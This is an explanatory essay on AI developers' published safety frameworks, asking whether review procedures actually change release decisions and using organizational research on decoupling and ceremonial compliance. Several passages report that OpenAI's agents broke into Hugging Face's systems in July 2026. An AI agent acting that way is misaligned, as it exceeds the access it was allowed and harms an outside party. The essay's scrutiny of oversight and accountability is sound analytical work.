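# When AI developers' safety procedures bind and when they are ceremonial

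## Safety frameworks and what it means for a procedure to bind

A safety framework is a policy that an AI developer publishes about its own most capable models. It covers how the company will test those models for severe risks, what it will do if it finds any, and who in the company decides. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. These documents go by many names, including responsible scaling policy, preparedness framework, and frontier safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) treats them all as corporate policies that set out how a company manages catastrophic risk and why its practices keep that risk acceptable.

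Most frameworks rest on if-then rules, such as OpenAI's rule for biology and chemistry. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse in place before outsiders get access, along with tighter security around the model. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers models that could, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. If a model reaches it, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

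METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. A later edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI followed with a beta framework that created an internal Safety Advisory Group. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later.

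METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve signatories that had published safety frameworks by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Of the other eight, six had published no framework, according to METR's online index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Twelve is best read as a minimum for late 2026. The number of documents has grown faster than the number of companies publishing them. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and OpenAI now has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet new rules in California and the European Union.

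All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison contained some provision for accountability, meaning oversight from inside or outside the company. But only nine set conditions for halting a deployment, and eight for halting development.

Anthropic has since moved further in that direction. Its original policy tied each level of capability to a set of required safeguards and promised a pause if the company could not supply them in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. For future models, it also prefers a strong argument that the risk is under control to a fixed list of safeguards, which it found too rigid. That may well be sensible, but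 more now depends on who judges the argument, when they see it, and what happens if they find it weak.

### The procedures companies have added

Some accountability procedures are as old as the frameworks. Anthropic's first version already provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recalls. Revisions have widened that job and built other procedures around it. There are five main kinds, and each has a clause in a current company document:

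- A named responsible officer. Anthropic keeps the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff responsible for implementing the policy. The officer approves development and deployment decisions, checks major contracts against the policy and makes judgment calls on what the policy means.
- Internal review before release. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, the company commits to a safety review before a model advances to its next stage. The stages run from research, to use by employees, to release.
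- Reports of non-compliance. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. The company undertakes to investigate promptly and to protect the person who reported.
- Notice to the board. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which explains the risks of its models and why it is going ahead with them. Once the chief executive and the officer have approved a report, they must promptly send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, together with their decisions and the internal feedback.
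- External review. Anthropic must have at least one outside organization review a Risk Report, and ask it to publish its findings, if the report covers a model that can automate AI research to a very high degree and the public version leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. It must also arrange an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, though that review may stay private.

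These clauses are recent and still changing. In November, METR's *Published company policies* still listed Anthropic's July 2026 edition as the latest. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in August *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new framework was coming. OpenAI has also given four outside evaluators access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

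The clauses specify when each person sees the evidence. Anthropic's board normally receives a Risk Report after management has approved it. The formal outside reviewers receive it within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment. Directors and reviewers can therefore object only after management has made its decision. However, if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves. The company also usually asks trusted outsiders to comment on the draft, and it says it is trying to move the formal outside review earlier.

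### The counterfactual test

A procedure binds if, without it, the company would have made at least some decisions differently, given the same model, managers, deadline and competitors. If every decision would have been the same, the procedure does not bind, however carefully staff carry it out.

Besides affecting whether a model is released, a procedure can change how many people work on safeguards, which customers get access, or how long testing lasts. Anthropic says its earlier policy was a "forcing function", meaning that a public commitment pushed through work that would otherwise have struggled to get priority and resources. If that is right, the policy was binding even in periods when it stopped no release. But this is the company's own account of what it would have done without the policy, which nobody can observe.

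That last problem is general. A review that has approved every model so far may have no way to reject one, or it may be so credible that teams fix their problems before they submit anything. The approval rate alone can't distinguish the two. Delays are ambiguous too. OpenAI writes that it has held back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Its review process may have produced that decision, but the company was also under heavy political pressure after the Hugging Face breach, and its leaders might have held the model back without any process.

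An outsider can trace how a bad result would reach the people who decide on a release. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence for each deployment and can recommend release, more evaluation or stronger safeguards. The company's leadership then decides. Under OpenAI's framework, leaders can reject the group's advice or act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster", in the company's own word. The board can reverse the leaders' decisions. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the board's power more strongly, saying that a committee of directors has the authority to delay a release until the company resolves the safety concerns.

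The authority to delay makes it possible for a review to bind, but it doesn't show that any review has, because a committee can hold a power for years without using it. Advice without a veto can also bind if leaders follow it when they could have ignored it, and they have more reason to follow it when they know the board may read it.

### A review that could not have mattered

Northfield, an invented developer, has a framework that requires a safety review at least ten days before any release. It has announced a new model for 1 June, and its sales team has promised the model to customers. Four reviewers run every test on their list and submit a forty-page report on 20 May, two days before the deadline. They have found that the model helps untrained users with dangerous laboratory work noticeably more than the previous one did, and they recommend three more weeks of testing. The head of safety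 must read the report and reply in writing, and she does so the same day. But she has no authority over the release date. A launch committee sets it, and the committee does not receive the report. Northfield schedules the extra testing for June and releases the model on 1 June.

An auditor would find a complete file, with a review done on time, every test completed and a signed reply. But no result could have delayed the release, because nobody who could move the date would have known about it. If the reviewers had found something far worse, the head of safety would have read a more alarming report and written a more worried reply, and the model would still have come out on 1 June.

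A small change to the rules would alter this. Northfield could bar any release while a recommendation for more testing is open, unless the chief executive and the board sign a waiver. They might sign every time, but they would have to put their names to each waiver, and at least one launch would probably be delayed.

Anthropic commissions a third-party review about once a year to check whether it kept to the main procedural commitments in its policy. The company specifies that this review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a check is useful because it would catch a company that skipped its safety reviews, but it would find no problems at Northfield.

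### Three ways a procedure can fail

A procedure fails most plainly when staff do not follow it. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and published its shortfalls, which remain on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy described. Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than minimal risk. Nothing in the account suggests bad faith, since the teams used the extra days to improve the tests. The company then narrowed the gap between policy and practice by relaxing the policy, extending the interval to six months on the grounds that the shorter one had led to rushed work.

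A company can also follow a procedure to the letter when the procedure cannot change the decision. Northfield has this problem, and again nobody there needs to be cynical for it to arise. The reviewers are diligent, the head of safety is worried, and the launch committee didn't know that choosing a date was a safety decision. Companies can even have good reasons to limit reviewers' power deliberately. A panel that can block everything can also block an urgent fix, and OpenAI's framework has a fast track for cases where a severe risk develops quickly.

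The hardest failure to see is when a company follows the procedure and changes its decisions because of it, but without reducing the danger. Weak testing can cause this. If a company's tests understate what its models can do and it follows the results faithfully, it will delay and release the wrong models. Anthropic found gaps of this type in its 2024 tests, although it thought they were unlikely to have hidden much.

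Competition may be another factor. Anthropic defends its 2026 rewrite by arguing that a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. On this view, a procedure could stop a release without reducing the overall risk. The argument is coherent, but it also suits a company that would rather not pause, and Anthropic concedes that the situation has not yet arisen. People can make the argument sincerely, which is partly why good intentions are a poor guide to whether a procedure works.

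### What to ask about a procedure

Dated reports and signatures can show that staff followed a procedure. They reveal little about whether a bad result could have changed the decision, and almost nothing about whether the danger shrank. Someone who has to judge a developer's procedure therefore needs several kinds of evidence, and it helps to know first why organizations adopt procedures they do not follow. After that, the questions are these:

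1. Does the text commit the company to anything? Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases like "may consider" for steps as large as pausing development.
2. Is one person or office responsible for making the procedure work, or does the duty belong to everyone and so to nobody?
3. Is the reviewer independent of the people under review? The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists genuinely independent audits among the things that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lack.
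4. Does the procedure have the staff, time and access it needs, and does anything happen to people who ignore it?
5. What can outsiders see, and what have they found when they looked?
6. Does the paperwork manage the danger, or the blame that would follow if something went wrong?
7. Does following the procedure reduce the risk?
8. Will courts and regulators accept the procedure as proof that a company acted responsibly, now that California and the European Union have written frameworks into their rules?
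9. Should companies publish commitments they may not meet? Anthropic already publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it calls public goals and "not hard commitments".

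## Why organizations adopt procedures they do not follow

A company may ignore its own rules without being careless or dishonest. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations take on offices, policies and programs because the people they depend on expect to see them. An organization can have these policies without staff following them, and sometimes it runs more smoothly that way.

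### How structure earns legitimacy

Before 1977, researchers who went inside organizations kept finding that staff broke rules, managers never carried out decisions, and inspections were too vague to coordinate anything. The usual theory at the time was that organizations add departments and rulebooks to coordinate complicated work. If so, it is odd that they have so much formal structure, since it often fails to control the work.

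Meyer and Rowan argue that society supplies ready-made ideas of what a proper organization looks like. They call these ideas myths, meaning rules that people accept as the rational way to do something, whether or not anyone has checked that they work. A myth in this sense need not be false. The owner of a building puts up No Smoking signs, even if nobody enforces them, because an owner without signs looks negligent. Managers commission economic forecasts that perhaps nobody reads or believes. If a plan fails, they can use the forecasts to show investors that they made the decision prudently.

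This leads to their third proposition: organizations that build approved elements into their formal structure gain legitimacy, and with it resources and a better chance of survival, even if those elements are useless.

Organizations that face the same audience therefore come to resemble one another, which sociologists call isomorphism. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes three ways this happens. Governments or powerful partners demand a structure, organizations copy each other when they are unsure what to do, and professionals carry the same training from one employer to the next. Safety frameworks seem to have spread through a mixture of these. The companies that signed up in Seoul had made a promise to governments, latecomers could copy Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents, and METR's comparisons show each developer what the others have included.

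Organizations also help write the rules. Meyer and Rowan give the example of carmakers, who try to influence the legal standard for a satisfactory car. AI developers may gain similar influence if courts and regulators treat their existing procedures as the model of compliance.

### Why the rules and the work pull apart

Approved rules are general, so they don't fit every case. A compulsory curriculum may not suit a particular class, and a bus company has to run its required routes even when the buses are nearly empty. The rules also conflict because they come from different sources. For example, everyone from the government to the individual teacher may claim the right to decide what a school teaches.

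General rules have already caused trouble for AI developers. Anthropic's three-month deadline for evaluations was easy for outsiders to understand and check, but it didn't suit the engineers who had to run the tests.

Meyer and Rowan list four responses to a mismatch between an organization's approved structures and its work, and they consider each only a partial solution. An organization can refuse the approved structures and rely on its efficiency, but it may struggle to prove that efficiency, and it loses the support that conformity brings. It can follow the rules rigidly and cut itself off from outsiders, but staff and customers eventually lose patience. It can admit that its structure doesn't fit its work, which damages its legitimacy. Or it can promise reform. People will tolerate an unworkable present if the future looks better, but managers who promise a proper structure admit that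 the current one isn't proper.

In 2024, Anthropic instead published its shortfall and relaxed the rule. Schools and hospitals can't easily relax their rules, because governments and professional bodies write many of them. An AI developer writes its own framework, and new laws only partly limit its freedom to change it. This complicates any search for decoupling, the lasting gap between policy and practice, because a company can close the gap by weakening the policy. The absence of a gap is therefore poor evidence that the policy controls what the company does.

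### Decoupling and good faith

Most organizations, on Meyer and Rowan's account, keep both the rules and the work by loosening the connection between them. Their fourth proposition is that tight control would bring the conflicts into the open and cost the organization legitimacy, so it decouples its formal structure from its activities, and the parts of the structure from each other. Meyer and Rowan describe several devices for doing this:

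- Managers delegate work to professionals and then leave them alone, so that much of what happens is out of management's sight.
- They keep goals vague, or count activities in place of results. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," as Meyer and Rowan put it.
- They avoid collecting data on performance, or make the data hard to find. Hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates, and schools play down measures of achievement.
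- They turn inspection into a ceremony, which takes place on schedule and finds little.
- They leave people to sort out practical problems informally, and they value staff who get along with others.

Northfield, the invented developer whose safety reviewers never reached the launch committee, had decoupled two parts of its structure from each other, though each worked well on its own.

Such an organization stays orderly because its members follow what Meyer and Rowan call a "logic of confidence and good faith", in which everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their job. Supervisors don't look too closely, and colleagues overlook anomalies to spare each other embarrassment. The fifth proposition is that the more an organization takes its structure from approved models, the more elaborately it displays confidence, satisfaction and good faith. The sixth is that these organizations try to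 minimize inspection by both their own managers and outsiders, because inspecting people publicly suggests that they might be incompetent or dishonest. Accreditors, trustees and government agencies often accept credentials and vague goals at face value, because trust makes for a more stable relationship than constant checking.

Meyer and Rowan insist that the resulting confidence is "in no way fraudulent", because people who publicly commit themselves to an organization also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. These people fix problems that the official rules would have made worse. When the rules don't fit the work, trusting people may be the most reasonable way to get their best efforts. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society worse overall.

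This defense has some merit. A safety researcher who believes in the company's framework probably tests more carefully than one who thinks it is a show. But the defense is weaker where the danger is rare and severe. Teachers who quietly make up for a bad curriculum can adjust because they see their pupils every day, whereas staff doing the same for a bad safety framework might get no warning before a disaster. The habit of assuming good faith would also discourage anyone from asking whether the staff's efforts were enough.

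### How well the account fits AI developers

If Meyer and Rowan's account applies to AI developers, we would expect developers to have similar frameworks but varied practices, to keep inspection light, and to produce little data on whether their safety work succeeds.

The documents are similar in outline, although more of those that METR compared provide for accountability than for a halt. Companies that mainly wanted legitimacy might well agree on the easy commitments and differ on the burdensome ones, but so might companies that sincerely disagreed about when to stop. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need comparable records of how several developers made their decisions, and those records are mostly internal.

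The evidence on whether AI developers try to minimize inspection is mixed. Anthropic's annual review of procedural compliance is close to what Meyer and Rowan mean by ceremonial inspection. But OpenAI has opened its internal systems to outside evaluators. An organization trying to minimize inspection would be unlikely to volunteer for that, unless the Hugging Face breach had made refusing more damaging than accepting.

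Meyer and Rowan would expect data on outcomes to be missing, and direct evidence that safeguards prevent catastrophes is scarce. Their theory isn't needed to explain this, because catastrophes are rare. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports and has admitted breaches of its policy, which is more openness than we would expect from a hospital that hid its cure rates. But much of this information concerns what a model can do and which safeguards are in place, so it is more like a count of patients treated than of patients cured.

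### Close control of products, loose control of safety

Meyer and Rowan place organizations on a continuum. At one end are producers, such as carmakers, whose output customers can evaluate easily. They succeed by being efficient, so their managers coordinate the work closely. At the other end are organizations whose methods are uncertain and whose output is hard to appraise, such as schools, government bureaucracies and research and development units. Customers and governments can inspect each car and sue the maker over it, but it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate in these ways.

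An AI developer's main product is closer to the car, even though doing research and development would seem to put the company with the schools. Customers can tell fairly soon whether a new model writes better code, and they can move to a competitor if it doesn't. The company therefore has good reason to set targets for this work, measure progress constantly and correct mistakes fast. Safety work gets much less of this feedback, because ordinary customers won't notice if, for example, a safeguard against biological misuse is too weak.

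Meyer and Rowan allow for such a mixture, since every organization has to do practical work and also account for itself to outsiders. A developer could therefore control its capability work tightly and its safety work loosely. If so, a record of well-run product launches would be weak evidence that the same company's safety reviews bind. This is an inference from the theory, not a finding about any particular developer. One way to check it would be to compare how a developer responds to a week's delay in a safety evaluation with how it responds to a week's delay in a product launch.

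But some safety failures are easy to see. After the Hugging Face breach, outsiders could tell without an audit that OpenAI's controls had failed. On this reasoning, developers will guard more tightly against visible failures than against those with no obvious victim, such as a model giving slightly too much help with a pathogen.

An activity's place on the continuum can also change. According to Meyer and Rowan, American schools once provided specific training judged by strict standards of efficiency, then moved towards vaguer services judged by certificates. Tests that outsiders can repeat would make safety work more like the car, while written arguments of the kind Anthropic now prefers could make it more like the diploma if nobody examines them closely.

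### Whether anyone intends it

Meyer and Rowan's account does not assume that anyone acts in bad faith. It also does not explain why two companies can face the same pressure and adopt the same policy, yet only one carries it out. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, looked for the explanation in the balance of power between the chief executive and the board.

They studied share buybacks, where practice is unusually easy to measure. A board approves a plan to buy back a certain number of the company's shares, and the company announces it. Investors tend to welcome the plan, partly because managers might otherwise spend the cash on expansion or perks. But the plan sets no date for the purchases, so management can buy only a fraction of the shares, or none.

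The sample was 412 large and medium-sized American companies from 1985 to 1991. These companies adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. For each year, Westphal and Zajac divided the number of shares a company bought by the number it could still buy under its plan. They also built an index of the chief executive's power from four measures: how long the executive had served compared with the directors, what share of the directors had joined after the executive, whether the executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned.

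Companies were more likely to leave their plans unfulfilled when the chief executive had more power over the board. They were also more likely to do so when powerful executives had reason to know it was possible, either from their own company's past or from other companies that shared directors with it.

Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, had already found something similar in executive pay. Many companies adopted long-term incentive plans meant to tie the chief executive's rewards to shareholders' interests, but 54 percent of the plans never led to a grant of any shares. This gap between adoption and use was especially common at companies with powerful chief executives or poor past performance. Later adopters were more likely than early ones to be seeking legitimacy rather than intending to use the plans.

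*Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998), a study of more than 400 corporations over ten years, found that symbolic measures could please shareholders and deter more substantive reforms. If this holds for AI developers, a weak safety framework could be worse than none, because it might relieve the pressure for a stronger one.

Investors who doubt a buyback plan can still profit from it if other investors are likely to welcome it, so having money at stake doesn't necessarily lead them to reject it. Beliefs about what others will approve of can also shift quickly. Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008) describes research by the same pair in which investors' reaction to buyback announcements went from negative to positive in the mid-1980s, as ideas about good corporate practice changed. Similarly, a business that buys AI services might doubt that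 a safety framework works and still prefer a supplier that has one, because its own board will ask whether the supplier has one.

The buyback study is good evidence that companies can announce a policy, benefit from it and not carry it out. It is weaker evidence that powerful chief executives cause this, since their companies may differ in other ways. Westphal and Zajac controlled for factors that earlier research had linked to buybacks, but other differences may remain. The same mechanism could easily operate at an AI developer. A pause limits managers' freedom to launch a product, much as a buyback limits their freedom to spend cash, and a weak board may let them avoid either. But nobody outside a developer can calculate what fraction of its safety framework it has carried out. The difference between early and late adopters is also an unreliable guide, because Anthropic published the first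 framework and has since loosened its commitments.

Crilly, Zollo and Hansen objected in *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (2012) that researchers treated companies as if one person ran them. They compared 17 multinationals in seven industries, each of which included at least one company that put its social responsibility policy into practice consistently and at least one that did so patchily. They interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, such as campaigners, regulators and union representatives.

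The 17 companies had made almost identical commitments on paper. All had ethical codes and reported at least partly under the same international guidelines, and 16 had joined the UN Global Compact, whose members promise to behave responsibly. The one that hadn't joined was among the companies that did the most in practice.

Crilly and his colleagues then found two combinations of circumstances that went with decoupling. One appeared at three companies that were faking it. Outsiders had trouble seeing what these companies did, and their executives thought of social responsibility mainly as a way to reduce risk. All three had put the staff responsible for it in communications or corporate relations. An executive at one of them described the attitude as "I do things well and I tell them even better."

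Three other companies were muddling through, with little sign that anyone at the top had set out to ignore the policy. Outsiders disagreed about what they wanted from these companies, managers disagreed among themselves, and headquarters left much of the implementation to regional offices or business units. A campaigner who had visited one company's factories in China concluded that even its headquarters staff didn't know enough about conditions there.

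Two companies carried out their policies thoroughly even though they were in industries where outsiders could see little. Their executives saw business opportunities in social responsibility and needed the trust of partners who were wary of being used for publicity. Three more did so because their managers largely agreed on what the company owed society, though outsiders did not.

The study covered only 17 companies, so these patterns are suggestive at best. The two routes account for 58 percent of the decoupling by the study's own measure, and Crilly and colleagues say they would need data over time to show what caused it. Social responsibility is also a looser idea than a safety framework, and a developer with a few frontier models has fewer places where a policy might not be carried out than a multinational with factories on several continents. Still, AI developers face customers who want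 speed and critics who want caution, and their research, product and security teams could easily interpret the same clause differently.

The two kinds of decoupling call for different remedies. If executives are faking it, a stronger board and more transparency to outsiders should help. If they are muddling through, exposure will mostly embarrass people who didn't know, and it would help more if managers agreed on what the policy requires and put someone in charge of it. Crilly and colleagues warn that aggressive campaigning may even make things worse by leading executives to think only about reducing risk, comply with the letter of the rules and put resources into politics. An assessor can get some idea of which problem a developer has by asking where the safety staff sit in the company and checking whether managers in different departments give the same account of what the framework requires.

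### How a paper policy becomes real

An organization can later start to follow a decoupled policy, a change researchers call recoupling. Tilcsik (2010), in *From Ritual to Reality*, followed a government agency in a post-communist country where powerful officials accepted a formal policy under outside pressure but carried on much as before. To appear compliant, they had to hire people with the right training. These recruits believed in the policy and began to put it into practice as they gained numbers and influence. A developer that hires safety specialists to make its framework look credible could likewise end up following it, provided that the specialists stay and rise to positions where they can affect a release.

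Enforcing a procedure that used to be ceremonial can be painful. For *The Myth Incarnate*, Hallett (2010) spent two years studying an urban elementary school where accountability had long been an official ideal with little effect on how teachers ran their classrooms. A new principal took the ideal seriously and began to supervise the teachers closely. The teachers lost their autonomy and routines, and they called the result "turmoil".

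An AI developer that starts to enforce rules its staff had treated as flexible should expect some turmoil too. Complaints would at least suggest that something had changed, though not that the new rules were bad, since staff are likely to resent any sudden loss of freedom. If a company announces a strict new safety procedure and it inconveniences nobody there, either the staff were already working that way or the procedure isn't affecting their work.

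## Does the text commit the company to anything?

Readers can check from the published document alone whether an outsider could later say that the company had broken a given clause. If nothing the company might do would count as a breach, nobody outside can hold it to that clause.

A complete commitment specifies who must act, what triggers the duty, what they must do, by when, what evidence they will leave, and what exceptions apply. Few clauses in company policies have all six parts, and a clause can often still work without one. But each missing part gives the company an answer to its critics. Without a deadline, for example, it can always claim that a missing report is on its way.

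### Two clauses from one framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, includes a fairly specific promise to publish the company's test results "for major deployments". A few lines away is a loose promise to have outsiders test its safeguards if "we deem that a deployment warrants third party stress testing".

| Part of the clause | Publishing results | Outside stress tests |
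|---|---|---|
| Actor | OpenAI | OpenAI, with unnamed third parties |
| Trigger | A "major" deployment | OpenAI's own view that the deployment warrants testing |
| Required act | Publish the scope of testing, the capability results, the reasons for deploying and any other decisive context | Work with third parties to evaluate the safeguards |
| Deadline | None | None |
| Evidence | The publication itself | None required by the clause |
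| Exception | OpenAI may redact or summarize where necessary | No high-quality testing is available |

If OpenAI released a flagship model without publishing results for it, anyone could point this out. OpenAI might reply that the release wasn't major or that the results were coming, but neither reply would be convincing a few months later. The clause has gaps, but it covers the most important cases.

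The second clause is loose because it requires outside stress tests only when OpenAI deems them warranted. If OpenAI released a model without them, no outsider could show that it had broken the clause. Both clauses contain the word "will", so counting how often a company writes "will" and "may" isn't enough to tell whether a text commits it to anything.

OpenAI could fix this by requiring outside tests for every model above its High threshold and announcing whenever it can't find a qualified tester. The exception would remain, but outsiders would know when OpenAI had used it.

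Some companies' policies contain clear triggers. Stelling and colleagues found that Naver, a South Korean internet company, promises evaluations every three months or whenever a model's performance increases sixfold. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself is met when a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this pace is sustained for several months. But eight of the twelve companies in the study had almost no numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities. None set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attacks.

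### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues did their study at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They took 65 criteria from a risk management framework that draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks. A company got 0 percent on a criterion that its own framework didn't mention and 100 percent if it met the highest possible standard. Firm commitments scored higher than discretionary ones. Two researchers divided the initial scoring, and two more reviewed all 780 scores. The study includes the reasoning and quotations behind each score.

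Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. A company that matched the top score on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

Governance scores ranged from 7 percent for Cohere to 49 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 20 percent. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 percent for explaining how they would decide whether to go ahead with a model. But seven scored 10 percent or less for having people who could challenge management, and seven scored zero for internal audit.

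Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks against a deliberately aspirational benchmark, and a framework lost points both for leaving a subject out and for hedging about it. Anthropic's 34 percent therefore doesn't mean that it keeps a third of its promises, or that it makes a third of the promises it should. They also scored whether a commitment was present, not whether it was a good one, so a company could do well with a precise threshold that was far too high to catch anything dangerous.

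There are other reasons for caution. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced. Raters who look at more than the frameworks also reach different results. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, whereas AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave them 5 and 20.

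The study's findings about wording therefore matter more here than its overall ranking. It concludes that vague commitments make it hard to predict a company's decisions, assess whether its planned responses are adequate, or determine afterwards whether it kept its word. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the current frameworks may be more useful to the companies themselves than to outsiders trying to hold them to account.

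Comparing successive editions of a framework can reveal more than a score. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places. It also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it may do so. Google DeepMind's second edition named three internal councils with a role in governance, but its third mentions only an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, though they note that a company can simplify its public text while strengthening what it does internally. In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic explained at length why it was removing its pledge to pause unilaterally.

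*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga and colleagues, 2024) provides another way to judge frameworks, with grades from A to F, seven criteria and 21 indicators. Its main advantage is that it separates effectiveness, meaning whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, from adherence and from assurance to outsiders. A framework could therefore get an A for effectiveness but an F for assurance if it gave outsiders no reason to believe in it.

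The rubric leaves more to the graders' judgment than SaferAI's checklists do, and it contains no sample commitments for companies to copy. Its creators suggest grading through surveys of outside researchers, workshops after which experts can revise their grades, or audits, the only one of the three methods that would use confidential information as well as the public text.

### Who can overrule whom

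A clause can state clearly what must happen and still let someone set it aside. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines what OpenAI's April 2025 text lets the company's chief executive, Safety Advisory Group and board do. It uses the idea of an affordance, roughly what an object makes possible or difficult for a particular person. In its scheme, a document can allow, encourage, discourage, request, demand or refuse an action, and only demands and refusals can't be bypassed.

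One analysis concluded that the framework doesn't require evaluation of any risk. It requests evaluations in three areas and gives low priority to 21 of the 24 categories in a widely used catalogue of AI risks. The chief executive, or someone they designate, appoints the advisory group and decides on resources for the work. According to the analysis, the framework requests board oversight but doesn't require it.

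The only prohibition Coggins and colleagues identify is that the advisory group can't "filibuster", so the firmest wording they found protects management's freedom to act.

Some of their argument goes too far. They find no demands in the framework, and one reason they give is that it is only a PDF file. By that standard no written policy could demand anything, and there would be no difference between OpenAI's two clauses. They also conclude that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "Medium" capabilities, partly because it removed the terms "low" and "medium" from the framework. OpenAI explained that those levels had played no operational part in its work, and removing the terms is weak evidence that it encourages such releases.

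OpenAI's text also contains firmer language, requiring that safeguards at the High threshold "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This is a real condition that staff could cite in an argument with management. But it is meant to restrain the company's leaders, and they have the final say on whether it has been met.

Later revisions address only part of this criticism. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) announced in May, covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as cyberattacks and weapons, so it partly meets the complaint about narrow scope. It also has a section on who is responsible for managing risk. But OpenAI mentions no change to the leaders' power to overrule the advisory group in the announcement, and states that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

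The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was strengthening its monitoring and building in safeguards earlier in development, alongside the rewrite of its Preparedness Framework it announced in August. These changes could be valuable, but they don't address who can overrule whom.

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity, and it still linked to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI didn't break a commitment, because it had written "expect", but many readers would have taken the sentence as an assurance that new rules would be in place in time.

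### When a competitor goes first

Several frameworks let a company relax its safeguards because of what another developer has done. OpenAI's allows this if a competitor releases a system with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support that claim.

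Coggins and colleagues see this clause as making OpenAI more tolerant of dangerous releases. It does, but it is also easier to check than the clause on outside stress tests, because OpenAI must announce when it uses the clause. If OpenAI relaxed a safeguard under the clause without announcing it, and the change later came out, outsiders could show that the company had broken its own rule.

The comparison with the competitor is harder to check, since neither company is likely to publish every detail of its safeguards. A race to the bottom is also still possible under the requirement to stay more protective. If a careless developer released a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, every other developer with a clause like OpenAI's could cut its own to slightly above that level, provided it judged that the overall risk would hardly change.

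Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a competitor's model already makes the same attack possible, Meta's duty may never arise, and the company has no exception to announce. The absence of a duty is harder for an outsider to notice than an open decision to relax a safeguard.

Google DeepMind's third edition also allows it to justify a release by comparing the added risk with the risk competitors' models already pose. Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a similar provision. Its current policy requires the board and the trust to approve such cases, so management no longer makes the final decision, though the argument may still be wrong.

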